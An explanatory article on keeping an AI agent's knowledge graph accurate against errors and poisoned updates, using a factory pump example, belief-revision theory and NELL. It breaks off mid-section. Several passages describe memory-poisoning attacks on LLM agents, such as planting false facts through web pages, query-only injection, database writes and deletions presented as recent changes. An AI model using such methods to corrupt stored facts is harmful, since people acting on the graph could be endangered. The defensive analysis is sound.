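# Keeping a knowledge graph accurate when an agent updates it online and attackers can influence the updates

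## Knowledge graphs, online updates and the ways they go wrong

A knowledge graph stores facts as separate statements that each link two things by a named relation. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a graph of data that people build "to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", with nodes for the things and edges for the relations. The phrase dates back to at least 1972, but its present use began with Google's announcement of its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Some graphs are public, such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Others belong to companies. *Saga* (Ilyas, Rekatsinas and colleagues, 2022) describes one at Apple that continuously takes in billions of facts and serves products that differ in how fresh and accurate their data must be.

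More recently, developers have used knowledge graphs as memory for agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. An agent adds, changes and removes facts as it works, and may rely on them minutes or months later. Often nobody reviews a change before it takes effect, and some of what the agent reads may come from people who want the graph to be wrong. A small example is the easiest way to see what determines whether a graph can stay accurate under these conditions.

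### Triples, rules and pump P7

Suppose that a maintenance agent in a factory keeps a graph of the factory's equipment. One entry is

(pump P7, maximum pressure, 6 bar)

A knowledge graph stores the maximum pressure of pump P7 as a triple: a subject (P7), a relation (maximum pressure) and a value (6 bar). Some weeks later the agent reads a technician's report that puts the maximum at 9 bar. Then an operator asks whether P7 may run at 8 bar. The answer comes from a rule that a pump may run at any pressure up to its maximum but not above it. P7 may not run at 8 bar if its maximum is 6, but it may if its maximum is 9. The answer is a derived fact, inferred rather than observed, so it may be wrong if the triple is wrong.

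The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains RDF, a common format for triples. In *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), an asserted triple is a claim that the relation holds, and a graph is a claim that all of its asserted triples hold. The new version also allows a triple to contain another triple without asserting it. A graph can therefore record that the technician claims a maximum of 9 bar for P7 without asserting that the technician is right.

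A schema adds rules about which kinds of thing exist and which relations and values they may have. Hogan and colleagues distinguish semantic schemas from validating schemas. A semantic schema lets software infer new facts. For example, if P7 is a centrifugal pump and all centrifugal pumps are pumps, software can infer that P7 is a pump. A validating schema checks the data already in the graph, for instance that a pump has at most one maximum pressure and that the value is a number in bar. These checks catch a value of "high" or a second maximum stored beside the first, but they don't catch 9 in place of 6, because 9 bar is an ordinary maximum for a pump.

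### From an observation to a used fact

The update pipeline has six steps between the technician's report and the operator's answer: extraction, entity resolution, merging, storage, selection and reasoning. Each step can fail in a different way.

Extraction turns text into triples, now usually by prompting a language model. If the technician wrote that P7 "held 9 bar during the pressure test", the model may record the test pressure as the maximum working pressure. *Automated Construction of a Knowledge Graph of Nuclear Fusion Energy* (2025), which describes a graph built from research paper abstracts, reports that the model's main errors in recognising named entities were inventing, missing and misclassifying them. Negation and changes of mind are also hard to extract correctly. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agent memory, gives an example in which a user who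 used to dislike parrots had become fascinated by them, but the stored memory was that the user dislikes parrots.

The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding whether two names refer to the same thing. The factory may have a pump called P7 in each of two halls, and if the graph merges them, a correct figure for one becomes a false figure for the other. Hogan and colleagues give the example of merging two tourism graphs, one for Chile and one for Cuba, which produces a single Santiago lying in both countries. Nine of the 19 practitioners in *Knowledge Graphs in Practice* (2023) reported trouble with ambiguous entities. The reverse mistake, creating two nodes for one machine, is harder to notice. If "P7" and "feed pump 7" become separate nodes, with 6 bar recorded on one and 9 bar on the other, no check for contradictions will compare the two figures.

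Merging determines what happens to the old value. The agent can replace 6 with 9, keep both, or reject the new value. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that settle conflicts by confidence scores or by recency. Recency is reasonable when the world changes and honest people report the changes, but it lets whoever writes last determine which value is kept. Some pipelines at least keep a record of the facts they retire. *DIAL-KG* (2026) groups each round's new entities, newly verified facts and facts for a deprecation log, and applies them all in one indivisible step.

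Systems compress stored entries and let some expire. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy of keeping frequently used entries may preserve a planted one and discard a sound one. It also describes a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the agent answers questions about it in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less when the experimenters edited the notes. "P7 can probably take 9 bar" may thus become "maximum 9 bar" even if nobody lies or misreads anything.

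A large graph does not fit into a language model's input, so a selector picks a few statements for each question. If it picks the 9 bar triple and leaves out the 6 bar one, the agent sees no conflict. Reasoning then applies the rule, and the derived fact can remain in the graph after its premise is withdrawn. If someone withdraws the 9 bar triple, "P7 may run at 8 bar" is still there because it was stored as a separate entry. *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?* (2020) argues for this reason that a system must track which facts went into each answer, as well as where each fact came from.

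Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so they cannot show where in this chain an error began. Chen and colleagues therefore annotated about 15,000 items that a memory should contain, along with the updates those items should undergo, and tested extraction, updating and question answering separately. The systems they evaluated produced and accumulated errors during extraction and updating, and these errors carried through to the answers. The test data were long conversations between a user and an assistant, so the share of errors from each stage could differ for equipment records. Still, the result suggests that improving only the final reasoning step would leave many of the errors in place.

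### Accuracy, consistency, coverage and currency

Accuracy is the share of the graph's current statements that are true of the world now. To make this precise, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, imagine an ideal graph that contains every true statement about the domain. Write K for the actual graph and I for the ideal one. Then

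accuracy = |K ∩ I| / |K|

coverage = |K ∩ I| / |I|

where the bars count statements. A graph with a single true triple has perfect accuracy and almost no coverage. The ideal graph is a fiction, and for loosely defined relations a doubtful one (Razniewski and colleagues ask whether eating chocolate counts as one of Einstein's hobbies), but for the rated pressures of a factory's pumps it makes good sense.

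Currency is how quickly the graph follows changes in the world. Hogan and colleagues call it timeliness and give the example of a graph that copies a flight timetable every hour when the timetable changes every minute. If fitters give P7 a stronger casing in March and the graph keeps the old limit until May, the once-correct limit is wrong for two months. Low currency therefore makes the graph less accurate, but checking the source again would correct this kind of error.

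Consistency is another matter altogether, since it concerns only how the graph's statements and rules fit one another. W3C calls a graph inconsistent when no possible arrangement of the world would make it true. Suppose that P7's real limit is 6 bar. The graph can then be in any of these states:

| Stored maximum for P7 | Consistent? | True? | May P7 run at 8 bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | yes | yes | no |
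| 9 bar | yes | no | yes |
| 6 bar and 9 bar | no | one of the two | both yes and no |
| none | yes | nothing to judge | unknown |

The second row is the dangerous one because the graph has no contradictions, yet an operator who trusts it will overload the pump. In the third row the graph contradicts itself, but if it holds a thousand triples and only the 9 bar entry is false, it is 99.9 percent accurate. The contradiction is useful here because it shows that something needs attention. Deleting the 6 bar entry would restore consistency but make the graph less accurate.

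Software cannot simply accept the third row either. Under W3C's definition, a graph entails a statement if the statement is true in every possible world where the graph is true. An inconsistent graph is true in no possible world, so it entails every statement, including that P7 may run at 800 bar. Formal methods for contradictory updates exist to prevent this. In practice, a program may not notice the conflict, because W3C lets implementers decide whether to detect inconsistencies. A reasoner can also resolve some apparent conflicts wrongly. The logical standards for web data let one thing have several names, so if a city can lie in only one country and Santiago is listed in both Chile and Cuba, a reasoner concludes that Chile and Cuba are the same country. It cannot reconcile 6 and 9 this way because they are different numbers.

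Yang and colleagues write that a self-refining memory cannot verify its knowledge against the real world through internal refinement alone. To check a fact about a pump, for example, someone has to read the plate on it or find a source that records what the plate says.

### A missing fact is not a denied fact

The last row of the table depends on whether the system treats a fact missing from the graph as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). Razniewski and colleagues use the example of an entry for Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system returns "no" and an open-world system returns "unknown". The entry also lacks her Russian and French citizenship, so a closed-world system would wrongly return "no" for those.

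Most large graphs follow the open-world convention because they can't realistically be complete. Under this convention, the absence of a fact is never enough on its own to justify answering "no". Hogan and colleagues describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, in which the owner declares certain parts of the graph complete. The factory might declare its list of pumps complete, but not their repair histories.

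The choice matters for updates because it determines how an agent interprets a deletion. Removing the 6 bar triple leaves an open-world system with no limit to apply, but the system does not infer that the limit is something other than 6. Suppose the graph also states that P7 is under a safety recall, and an attacker deletes that statement. An open-world agent can no longer determine whether there is a recall, and a cautious one would ask. A closed-world agent concludes that there is no recall, so under that convention an attacker can introduce a falsehood by deleting a statement as well as by inserting one.

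### Four sources of error, and the record that separates them

Data quality was the most common complaint among the practitioners in *Knowledge Graphs in Practice*, with 15 of the 19 describing missing, incorrect or obsolete data. Falsehoods in a graph that an agent updates have four sources, which need different remedies.

Honest mistakes include recording a test pressure as a maximum and attaching a figure to the wrong P7. Rereading the source document usually exposes them. An outdated fact was correct when someone wrote it, so rereading the old document won't reveal the problem. The agent needs newer evidence and some idea of how long the fact was likely to stay true.

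Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as new updates build on earlier errors. Suppose the agent has stored 9 bar for P7. It notices that P8 is the same model and infers 9 bar for P8, then for the whole model range. Later it rejects a correct report of 6 bar for P12 because the report disagrees with three existing entries. Those entries look like independent support, but they all descend from one misreading. An experiment that Lin and colleagues recount suggests that drift is hard to undo. In it, an agent repeatedly distilled new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it. Skills are procedures, not triples, but a derived triple has descendants in the same way.

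The fourth source is the poisoned update, a change that an attacker causes in order to make the graph, or the answers drawn from it, wrong. Attackers choose which facts to corrupt, whereas honest mistakes are untargeted, and many concern facts that no one will ever look up. An attacker who wants P7 to burst needs one false triple in the right place, which barely changes the average accuracy of a graph with a million statements. Studies of attacks therefore report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions or tasks on which the attacker gets the desired result.

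In all four cases the graph may contain exactly the same triple, (pump P7, maximum pressure, 9 bar). Telling them apart requires provenance, the record of where a statement came from, who wrote it and what it was derived from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for this with three basic types: entities, such as the report and the triple; activities, such as the extraction; and agents, which bear responsibility. The record for P7 might show that the maintenance agent, acting on behalf of the plant's operator, extracted the triple from the technician's report in a run on 3 May.

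Provenance shows who made a claim, but not whether it is true. It is also easy to lose. If the agent summarises a web page and stores the summary, a careless record may name the agent as the source, so that a stranger's text is trusted as much as the agent's own work. *Ground Truth First* (2026) mentions two other ways that untrusted text can gain undeserved trust, an echo through a trusted tool and manufactured corroboration. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes labelling every item by the channel on which it arrived (user, trusted tool, agent or untrusted outside source) and never by its content, so that a forged datasheet is not trusted more for naming the manufacturer. This assumes that the channels themselves are authenticated, a limit that *Always-On Agents* (2026) also notes.

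### What the attacker can reach

How much a defence must withstand depends on the attacker's access. Lin and colleagues group attacks on the writing stage by whether the attacker can write to the stored corpus, can only send queries, or can only influence what the agent observes. A graph with several writers needs a fourth level, between sending queries and writing to the corpus.

At the lowest level, the attacker publishes text that the agent may read, such as a forum post about P7's model or a counterfeit datasheet. The false claim must then survive extraction, entity resolution and merging, and the attacker cannot observe these steps. Publishing text is still enough in some systems. Lin and colleagues cite eTAMP, an attack that works through a web page the agent visits during normal browsing, without direct contact between attacker and agent. The attack may take effect much later, when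 the agent is no longer reading the page, and *Always-On Agents* notes that filtering the current input cannot undo an earlier write.

Someone who can send the agent ordinary messages has more control. For example, a contractor with access to the factory's chat could tell the agent that P7 has a new casing and now takes 9 bar, see how the agent responds, and rephrase if necessary. According to Lin and colleagues, the MINJA attack showed that an attacker can put lasting malicious records into an agent's memory using only queries.

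An attacker with legitimate write permission avoids most of the remaining obstacles. The attacker may be a dishonest employee, or may have taken over one of several agents that share the graph. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a compromised agent can write entries that its peers then read, so that one breach contaminates many agents. The attacker can also skip extraction and submit a triple directly, and the provenance record will correctly show that it came from a writer the system trusts.

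At the highest level, the attacker changes the database itself. The best-known demonstration, AgentPoison (2024), attacked stores of text passages and past records, not graphs. Lin and colleagues put its success at over 80 percent with less than 0.1 percent of the store poisoned. *Ground Truth First* separates two figures: the poisoned entry was retrieved in 82 percent of cases, and the attack achieved its final effect in 62.6 percent. A store that is more than 99.9 percent clean can therefore still fail on most of the questions the attacker targets. An attacker at this level bypasses every check that runs when a fact enters the graph. Unless the provenance record is kept out of the attacker's reach, the attacker can replace 6 with 9 and edit the record to show the manufacturer as the source.

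## Restoring consistency after a contradictory update

Suppose that the 6 bar maximum for P7 came from the manufacturer's datasheet and the technician's report of 9 bar is false. The agent cannot consistently keep both figures, the rule that each pump has one maximum, and the operating rule that decides whether P7 may run at 8 bar. Computer scientists and logicians have developed three main approaches to this problem since the 1970s. Truth maintenance systems record the reasons for each statement, so that a program can withdraw one statement and find everything that depended on it. Belief revision theory sets conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. Methods from database repair research leave the contradiction in the data and restrict the answers that a query may return.

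### Withdrawing a premise and everything derived from it

A truth maintenance system works alongside a reasoning program and records each inference the program draws. Doyle, who described an influential version in 1979, calls these records reasons or justifications and uses them to trace the consequences of a change. His system gives each statement a node, which is "in" while the system believes the statement and "out" otherwise. A node can be out without the system believing the opposite.

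A justification has two lists, and it is valid as long as everything on the first is in and everything on the second is out. The justification for 9 bar might have "the technician reported 9 bar" on its first list and "the technician was mistaken" on its second. The 9 bar entry then stays in until something supports the idea that the technician was mistaken. The 6 bar entry rests on the datasheet in the same way. The justification for "P7 may run at 8 bar" has the 9 bar entry and the operating rule on its first list and nothing on its second.

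When the 6 bar and 9 bar entries are both in, the inference program reports a contradiction. The system follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind the contradiction, which here are the two pressure entries. Doyle uses "assumption" for a node that depends on another node being out. The system picks one entry as the culprit and supplies a reason to doubt it. If it picks 9 bar, it adds a justification for "the technician was mistaken" that cites the report and the 6 bar entry. The 9 bar entry then goes out, and so does "P7 may run at 8 bar" unless it has other support.

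However, nothing in the procedure favours the true figure. If the system marks 6 bar as wrong, the same steps lead it to conclude that the datasheet is mistaken and to keep the permission to run at 8 bar.

Justifications also help against drift. If the agent inferred 9 bar for P8 from the figure for P7, and then for the whole model range, withdrawing P7's figure also withdraws the others. The agent may even have recorded the figure for the model range as a reason for P7's. Doyle's system does not accept such circular support, so the 9 bar entries are still withdrawn once the technician's report is gone.

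Doyle's design works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare the 6 bar and 9 bar versions of the factory. To avoid this, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, labelled each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Let A be the decision to trust the datasheet and B the decision to trust the technician's report. The labels are then:

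| Statement | Holds under |
|---|---|
| P7's maximum is 6 bar | {A} |
| P7's maximum is 9 bar | {B} |
| P7 may run at 8 bar | {B} |
| P7 may not run at 8 bar | {A} |
| P7 may run at 5 bar | {A} or {B} |

The combination {A, B} is contradictory, so the system stores it as a "nogood" and removes it from every label. In classical logic, the two figures together entail that P7 may run at 800 bar. Here that conclusion would depend on both A and B, so its label is empty and the system does not accept it. Statements that need only one of the two assumptions remain available, and the last row shows that the agent can approve 5 bar without resolving the contradiction.

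The system computes a new conclusion's label from the labels of its premises. Suppose a pipe may run at 8 bar if P7 may and if its valve can take the pressure, and the valve's rating depends on a third assumption, C. The conclusion that the pipe may run at 8 bar then has the label {B, C}. In general, the system forms the union of one set from each premise's label, and repeats this for every combination. It then removes any set that contains a nogood or a smaller set already in the label.

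De Kleer makes a justification easy to withdraw by attaching an extra assumption to it in advance. Here that assumption is B, so withdrawing the report means declaring {B} a nogood. He advises against deleting the justification directly, because the system would have to recompute the labels of everything that depends on it. If a recorded contradiction had depended on it, every label in the system might need correction.

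With n assumptions there can be up to 2ⁿ contexts, so a thousand separately sourced triples allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. According to de Kleer, the method is still practical at that size because the system only examines the combinations its inferences require. Labels can still grow explosively on some problems.

A more serious limit for an agent's graph is that the records have to be complete. If a second technician also reports 9 bar, the label becomes {B} or {D}, where D is the decision to trust the second report. If the first report is then withdrawn, 9 bar stays in the graph. This is wrong if the second technician copied the figure from the first report instead of measuring the pump, but the system can detect that only if someone recorded the copying. Language models make this harder, since a model may write a triple after reading fifty statements without any reliable record of which ones influenced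 it. Listing all fifty as joint premises would be safe, but withdrawing any one of them would then also remove a lot of sound information.

Contradictions can also guide an investigation. LOCAL, an earlier program by de Kleer, looked for faults in electronic circuits by predicting how a circuit would behave if every component worked. When predictions conflicted, the assumptions behind the conflict narrowed the fault down to a few components. The best next measurement was the one that would reveal the most about the assumptions still in doubt. For P7, the labels trace the contradiction to the datasheet and the report, so the agent could ask someone to read the plate on the pump.

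### The AGM postulates

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, studied what truth maintenance, or any technique like it, should achieve. Their theory, known by their initials as AGM, represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows logically from it. Expansion, written K+φ, adds a statement φ and its consequences without checking for contradictions. Contraction, K÷φ, removes enough beliefs that φ no longer follows. Revision, K\*φ, adds φ while keeping the result consistent.

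AGM has six basic postulates for revision. Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*φ = Cn(K\*φ) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | φ ∈ K\*φ | The result contains the new statement. |
| Inclusion | K\*φ ⊆ K+φ | Revision adds nothing beyond what K and φ together entail. |
| Vacuity | if ¬φ ∉ K, then K+φ ⊆ K\*φ | If φ does not conflict with K, the agent gives up nothing. |
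| Consistency | K\*φ is consistent if φ is | Only a self-contradictory input produces a contradictory result. |
| Extensionality | if φ ≡ ψ, then K\*φ = K\*ψ | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

Two further postulates deal with learning φ and ψ together: K\*(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K\*φ)+ψ and, if ¬ψ ∉ K\*φ, (K\*φ)+ψ ⊆ K\*(φ∧ψ). So if ψ is compatible with the result of revising by φ, learning both at once leads to the same beliefs as revising by φ and then adding ψ.

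Revision can be defined through contraction by the Levi identity:

K\*φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ

Let φ be "P7's maximum is 9 bar". To accept φ, the agent first gives up the beliefs that rule it out, then adds it. K contains "P7's maximum is 6 bar" and the rule that a pump has only one maximum, so it also contains ¬φ. To remove ¬φ, AGM contraction starts with the largest subsets of K that do not entail it. A selection function picks the best of these, and K÷¬φ is the intersection of the chosen subsets. Some of the largest subsets keep both the one-maximum rule and the operating rule but drop the 6 bar maximum. Any subset that keeps the 6 bar maximum has to drop the one-maximum rule and weaken the operating rule, because under that rule maximums of 6 and 9 bar lead to opposite conclusions about running at 8 bar.

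One way to make this choice is by entrenchment, a ranking of statements by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. An engineer would probably rank general rules about pumps above one pump's figure. The agent would then replace 6 bar with 9 bar and conclude that P7 may run at 8 bar. Ranking 6 bar above the rules would not keep the false figure out, because entrenchment only determines which old beliefs the agent gives up. The agent would give up the rules instead and still accept 9 bar.

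The postulates permit some very poor revisions. One operation that satisfies all eight adds φ when there is no conflict and otherwise keeps only φ and its consequences. An agent that used this operation would read the technician's report and forget everything else it knew about the factory.

AGM contraction also has a disputed property called recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it as the requirement that removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose the false 9 bar entry is in K and an engineer withdraws the weaker claim that P7's maximum is above 7 bar. The agent must also remove the 9 bar entry, because it entails that claim. Later, a test shows that the maximum is above 7 bar but doesn't give an exact figure. Under recovery, the agent believes 9 bar again, although nobody has offered new evidence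 for it.

Recovery does not generally hold for belief bases, which contain only the statements the agent holds in their own right, leaving it to derive the rest when needed. A knowledge graph is closer to a belief base than to a logically closed set. If the agent deletes the 9 bar triple and keeps nothing that depended on it, learning that the maximum is above 7 bar does not restore the triple.

*From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field (Almeida and Casals, 2026), gives three reasons why AGM is difficult to put into practice. First, AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. This matters less for P7, where finding the conflict only requires checking the other maximum pressures for the same pump, than for a schema with many interacting rules. Second, AGM needs an entrenchment ranking or selection function but offers little guidance on how to obtain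 one from users, data or experts. Third, it also offers little guidance on the data structures, algorithms and architecture of a working system.

The survey covers approximate operators and "anytime" algorithms, which trade some of the theory's guarantees for speed. It also covers work from 2024 that applies contraction to ontologies, the formal schemas behind many knowledge graphs, by looking for repairs that lose as little information as possible. Almeida and Casals still describe putting belief revision into real-world agents as the field's next step, and they consider the theory of belief bases mature enough for it.

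### Whether to accept the new statement at all

The success postulate reflects the original theory's assumption that new information is more reliable than old, which an attacker can exploit. If a false statement reaches the revision step as φ, the agent accepts it however much evidence K contains against it. One report of 9 bar would override a hundred inspection records of 6 bar. A later true report would restore 6 bar by the same postulate, but the attacker could then send 9 bar again, as in a system that merges by recency.

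One response is for the agent to accept the statement "the technician reported 9 bar" instead of the reading itself. That statement is true even if the technician was wrong, so accepting it does no harm. But the agent still needs a policy for deciding whom to believe when it infers facts about pumps from such reports.

A more direct reply is to give up the success postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term non-prioritised belief change for models that reject some inputs. In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of statements that it is willing to accept. Writing ⊛ for the new operation,

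K⊛φ = K\*φ if φ ∈ C, and K⊛φ = K otherwise.

In other versions, the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs, or accepts only part of an input. If the technician reported both a new seal and a maximum of 9 bar, the agent might record the seal and reject the maximum.

How well this works depends on C. If the agent judges a statement by its content alone, it will refuse 800 bar but accept 9 bar, which is the kind of figure an attacker would choose. A rule that protects existing entries would keep 9 bar out of P7's record, but it would protect false entries equally. The agent that rejected a correct report of 6 bar for P12 because three existing entries disagreed with it was following such a rule. If the graph has no maximum for a pump yet, a false maximum won't conflict with any existing belief, so testing for conflict offers no protection.

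Judging statements by their source uses information that the logic does not supply, such as an estimate of how often each source is right. When no source has priority, belief merging is a way to combine them. It takes claims from several sources and constraints such as "one maximum per pump", and searches for the consistent result closest to the claims as a whole.

The outcome depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose two sources give 6 bar for P7 and one gives 9. A rule that minimises the number of sources in disagreement picks 6, but two more false reports of 9 bar would change the result to 9. A rule that minimises the largest difference in bar from any single source picks 7.5, which no source reported and which would still overload the pump. Extra copies of the 9 bar report leave this result unchanged, but a single false report of 20 bar moves it to 13. The first rule is therefore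 vulnerable to an attacker with many identities, and the second to an attacker who makes one extreme claim.

### When the pump itself has changed

AGM revision assumes that the old beliefs and the new statement describe the same unchanging situation. If the world has changed, the agent needs a different operation, called update. Revision and update can give different results even from the same premises.

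Suppose the agent knows that at least one of two valves, V1 and V2, is open, but not which, and then learns that V1 is closed. If this describes the same moment as the earlier information, V2 must be open, and revision gives that answer. If instead someone has just closed V1, the agent can no longer tell whether V2 is open, because V1 may have been the only open valve, in which case both are now closed. Update gives this answer because it takes each situation that was possible before, changes it as little as the new information requires, and collects the results.

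If the new figure for P7 comes from a corrected reading of the datasheet, the agent should perform a revision, because the old figure was never true and anything the agent concluded from it about past operation is also suspect. If the fitters changed the casing, the agent should perform an update. The 6 bar limit was correct until then, so the agent should keep it as history. Some deployed memory systems do this by giving each fact a validity interval.

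An attacker can make a false update harder to refute by presenting it as a recent change rather than a correction. If the attacker claims that the datasheet is wrong about pump P7, the agent can check the datasheet. But the claim "The fitters replaced P7's casing yesterday" is consistent with the datasheet and every earlier inspection, so none of that evidence counts against it. To test the claim, the agent would need evidence about yesterday's work, such as a work order or a new inspection of the pump.

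### Answering queries without choosing a side

Before anyone knows which figure is right, an operator may still have questions about P7. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, showed how to answer some of them from the contradictory data. Their method relies on repairs. A repair of a database D is a database D′ that satisfies all the constraints and differs from D as little as possible. The difference is the set of facts that one would have to delete or insert to turn D into D′:

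D Δ D′ = (D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D)

D′ is a repair of D if it satisfies the constraints and no proper subset of the changes from D to D′ would be enough to satisfy them. With 6 and 9 bar both recorded for P7, there are two repairs, one keeping each figure. Deleting both figures would also satisfy the one-maximum rule, but the result is not a repair because deleting one is enough.

As Bertossi, in *Database Repairing and Consistent Query Answering*, defines them, the consistent answers to a query are those obtainable from all the repairs. Another common name for them is certain answers. In symbols, if Q(D′) is the set of answers that query Q returns on D′, then

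certain answers = ⋂ Q(D′), taken over all repairs D′ of D.

| Question about P7 | Repair with 6 bar | Repair with 9 bar | Certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May it run at 5 bar? | yes | yes | yes |
| May it run at 8 bar? | no | yes | neither answer |
| May it run at 10 bar? | no | no | no |
| What is its maximum? | 6 bar | 9 bar | no figure |

While the dispute remains open, an operator may run P7 at 5 bar but not at 10 bar. The same conclusions hold under both A and B in de Kleer's system.

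The number of repairs grows quickly with the number of conflicts. If ten pumps each have two conflicting maximum pressures, and the conflicts are independent, each repair keeps one of the two values for each pump, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 repairs. With twenty such pumps, there would be over a million. A program that built and queried every repair would soon become unusable.

For many queries it does not have to. Arenas and colleagues gave a method that computes consistent answers by an iterative procedure, which rewrites the query and runs the new version on the contradictory database itself. "Which pumps have which maximum pressure?" becomes "Which pumps have a maximum pressure for which the database records no other value?" In logical notation, the condition Max(x, v) turns into

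Max(x, v) ∧ ∀w (Max(x, w) → w = v)

The rewritten query leaves out the ten disputed pumps and returns the rest, without constructing any of the 1,024 repairs. The 1999 paper proved that, for some classes of constraints and queries, the method returns all the consistent answers and no others.

Other queries are much harder. Suppose pumps and valves both have disputed pressure ratings, and an engineer asks whether any pump has the same rating as any valve. The answer is certainly yes only if a match remains however one settles the disputes. To show that it isn't certain, one must find a choice of ratings that avoids every match. The choices affect one another, because picking 9 bar for one pump rules out 9 bar for every valve. Finding such a choice is in general as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, so the query is co-NP-complete. Some queries of intermediate difficulty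 have an efficient algorithm but no simple rewriting like the one above. With richer constraints, where a repair may have to insert facts as well as delete them, the problem can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

Consistent query answering prevents an attacker from making 9 bar a certain answer by adding a 9 bar triple, as long as the true 6 bar triple remains in the graph and could survive a repair. The attacker can, however, remove 6 bar from the certain answers. Every repair contained 6 bar before the attack, but now one repair lacks it, so a query for P7's maximum returns nothing. One false triple is enough to suppress one true fact. The false triple need not be plausible, since a maximum of 800 bar would work as well as 9 bar unless another constraint excludes it.

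The effect depends on what the agent does with an empty answer. If a cautious agent stops and asks, the attacker has only caused a delay. But suppose each pump has a single safety status and the true status of P7 is "recalled". If an attacker adds "cleared", neither status is certain. A closed-world agent would conclude that P7 is not under recall, just as if the attacker had deleted the true triple. The protection against substitution also disappears if the attacker can delete the 6 bar triple, or if the graph never had one. Nothing then contradicts the 9 bar triple, so every repair contains it.

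### Why consistency does not settle the pressure

Each method delivers a form of consistency, and each needs some outside judgement before it can give a maximum for P7.

| Method | What it guarantees | What someone must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's truth maintenance | No known contradiction remains among current beliefs | Which assumption to blame |
| De Kleer's labels | No conclusion rests on assumptions known to conflict | Which assumptions to adopt |
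| AGM revision | The result is consistent if the input is | An entrenchment ranking, and an input worth accepting |
| Credibility-limited revision | The same, and old beliefs stay as they were if the agent refuses the input | The set of credible statements |
| Belief merging | The result meets the constraints, if they are consistent | The sources to include and a measure of closeness |
| Consistent query answering | All certain answers hold together in every repair | A way to choose between repairs when no figure is certain |

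Better algorithms would not remove the need for that judgement. Imagine two factories whose graphs contain the same triples, rules and provenance records. In each, a datasheet gives 6 bar for P7 and a technician's report gives 9. The datasheet is right in the first factory, but in the second the manufacturer misprinted it and the technician is right. A method that uses only the contents of the graph, with the same settings, must return the same result in both factories, so any figure it returns is wrong in at least one. It can avoid error in both only by returning no figure. To do better, a method must use something that differs between the factories, such as the plate on the pump.

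## NELL: drift in a system that learned from its own output

Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) began reading the web around the clock in January 2010. It stored what it read as a graph of beliefs and used those beliefs to learn how to read more. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, report a 67-day run in which NELL added 242,453 beliefs. They estimated how many of the beliefs added in each third of the run were true, so their figures show drift over time.

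### How beliefs became training data

NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. The researchers supplied 10 to 15 examples of each, and four programs proposed additions. The first searched two billion sentences for phrases that tend to surround known examples. For newspapers, it learned the pattern "op-ed page of X" and could then propose other names that appeared in place of X. The second looked for web pages that list known examples and proposed other entries from the same lists and tables. The third classified phrases by their form, so it would treat a name ending in "peak" as probably a mountain. The fourth learned rules for inferring new relations from stored ones, such as the rule that athletes in the NBA play basketball.

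A separate program, the Knowledge Integrator, decided which candidates to promote to beliefs. It promoted a candidate if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. The phrase-matching program calculated its probabilities as

1 − 0.5ᶜ

where c is the number of learned patterns that had picked out the candidate. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so four patterns were enough for promotion without support from any other program. The formula treats each pattern as fresh evidence, although all four may come from the same mistaken belief.

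After each round, which took about a day, the programs retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs. In this version of NELL, promotion was permanent, so a false belief remained a training example for the rest of the run.

### How web cookies became baked goods

Carlson and colleagues trace one error through this loop. NELL already listed cookies as baked goods. The phrase-matching program found "cookies" in sentences about web browsers and learned "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods. That pattern matched "persistent cookies", which are small files that a website leaves on a visitor's computer. The program that classified phrases by their form also rated "persistent cookies" highly because it ended in "cookies". Since both programs now supported the same claim, the integrator accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

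The belief about cookies that started this error was true, but NELL failed at entity resolution. It stored strings of text rather than the things they refer to, so it could not separate the two meanings of "cookies". A truth maintenance system that traced the new belief back to its premises would have found no false statement about cookies to withdraw. It would have helped only if it had also recorded the pattern as a premise and someone had noticed that the pattern was bad.

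### Four safeguards and their gaps

Carlson and colleagues expected errors to accumulate and designed NELL to limit them. Their first safeguard was to use several programs that make different kinds of mistakes. If two programs are each wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in a hundred. In the cookie case the errors were not independent, because both programs had learned from the same belief. NELL could also promote high-confidence candidates without agreement between programs, and about 43 percent of promoted beliefs had support from only one.

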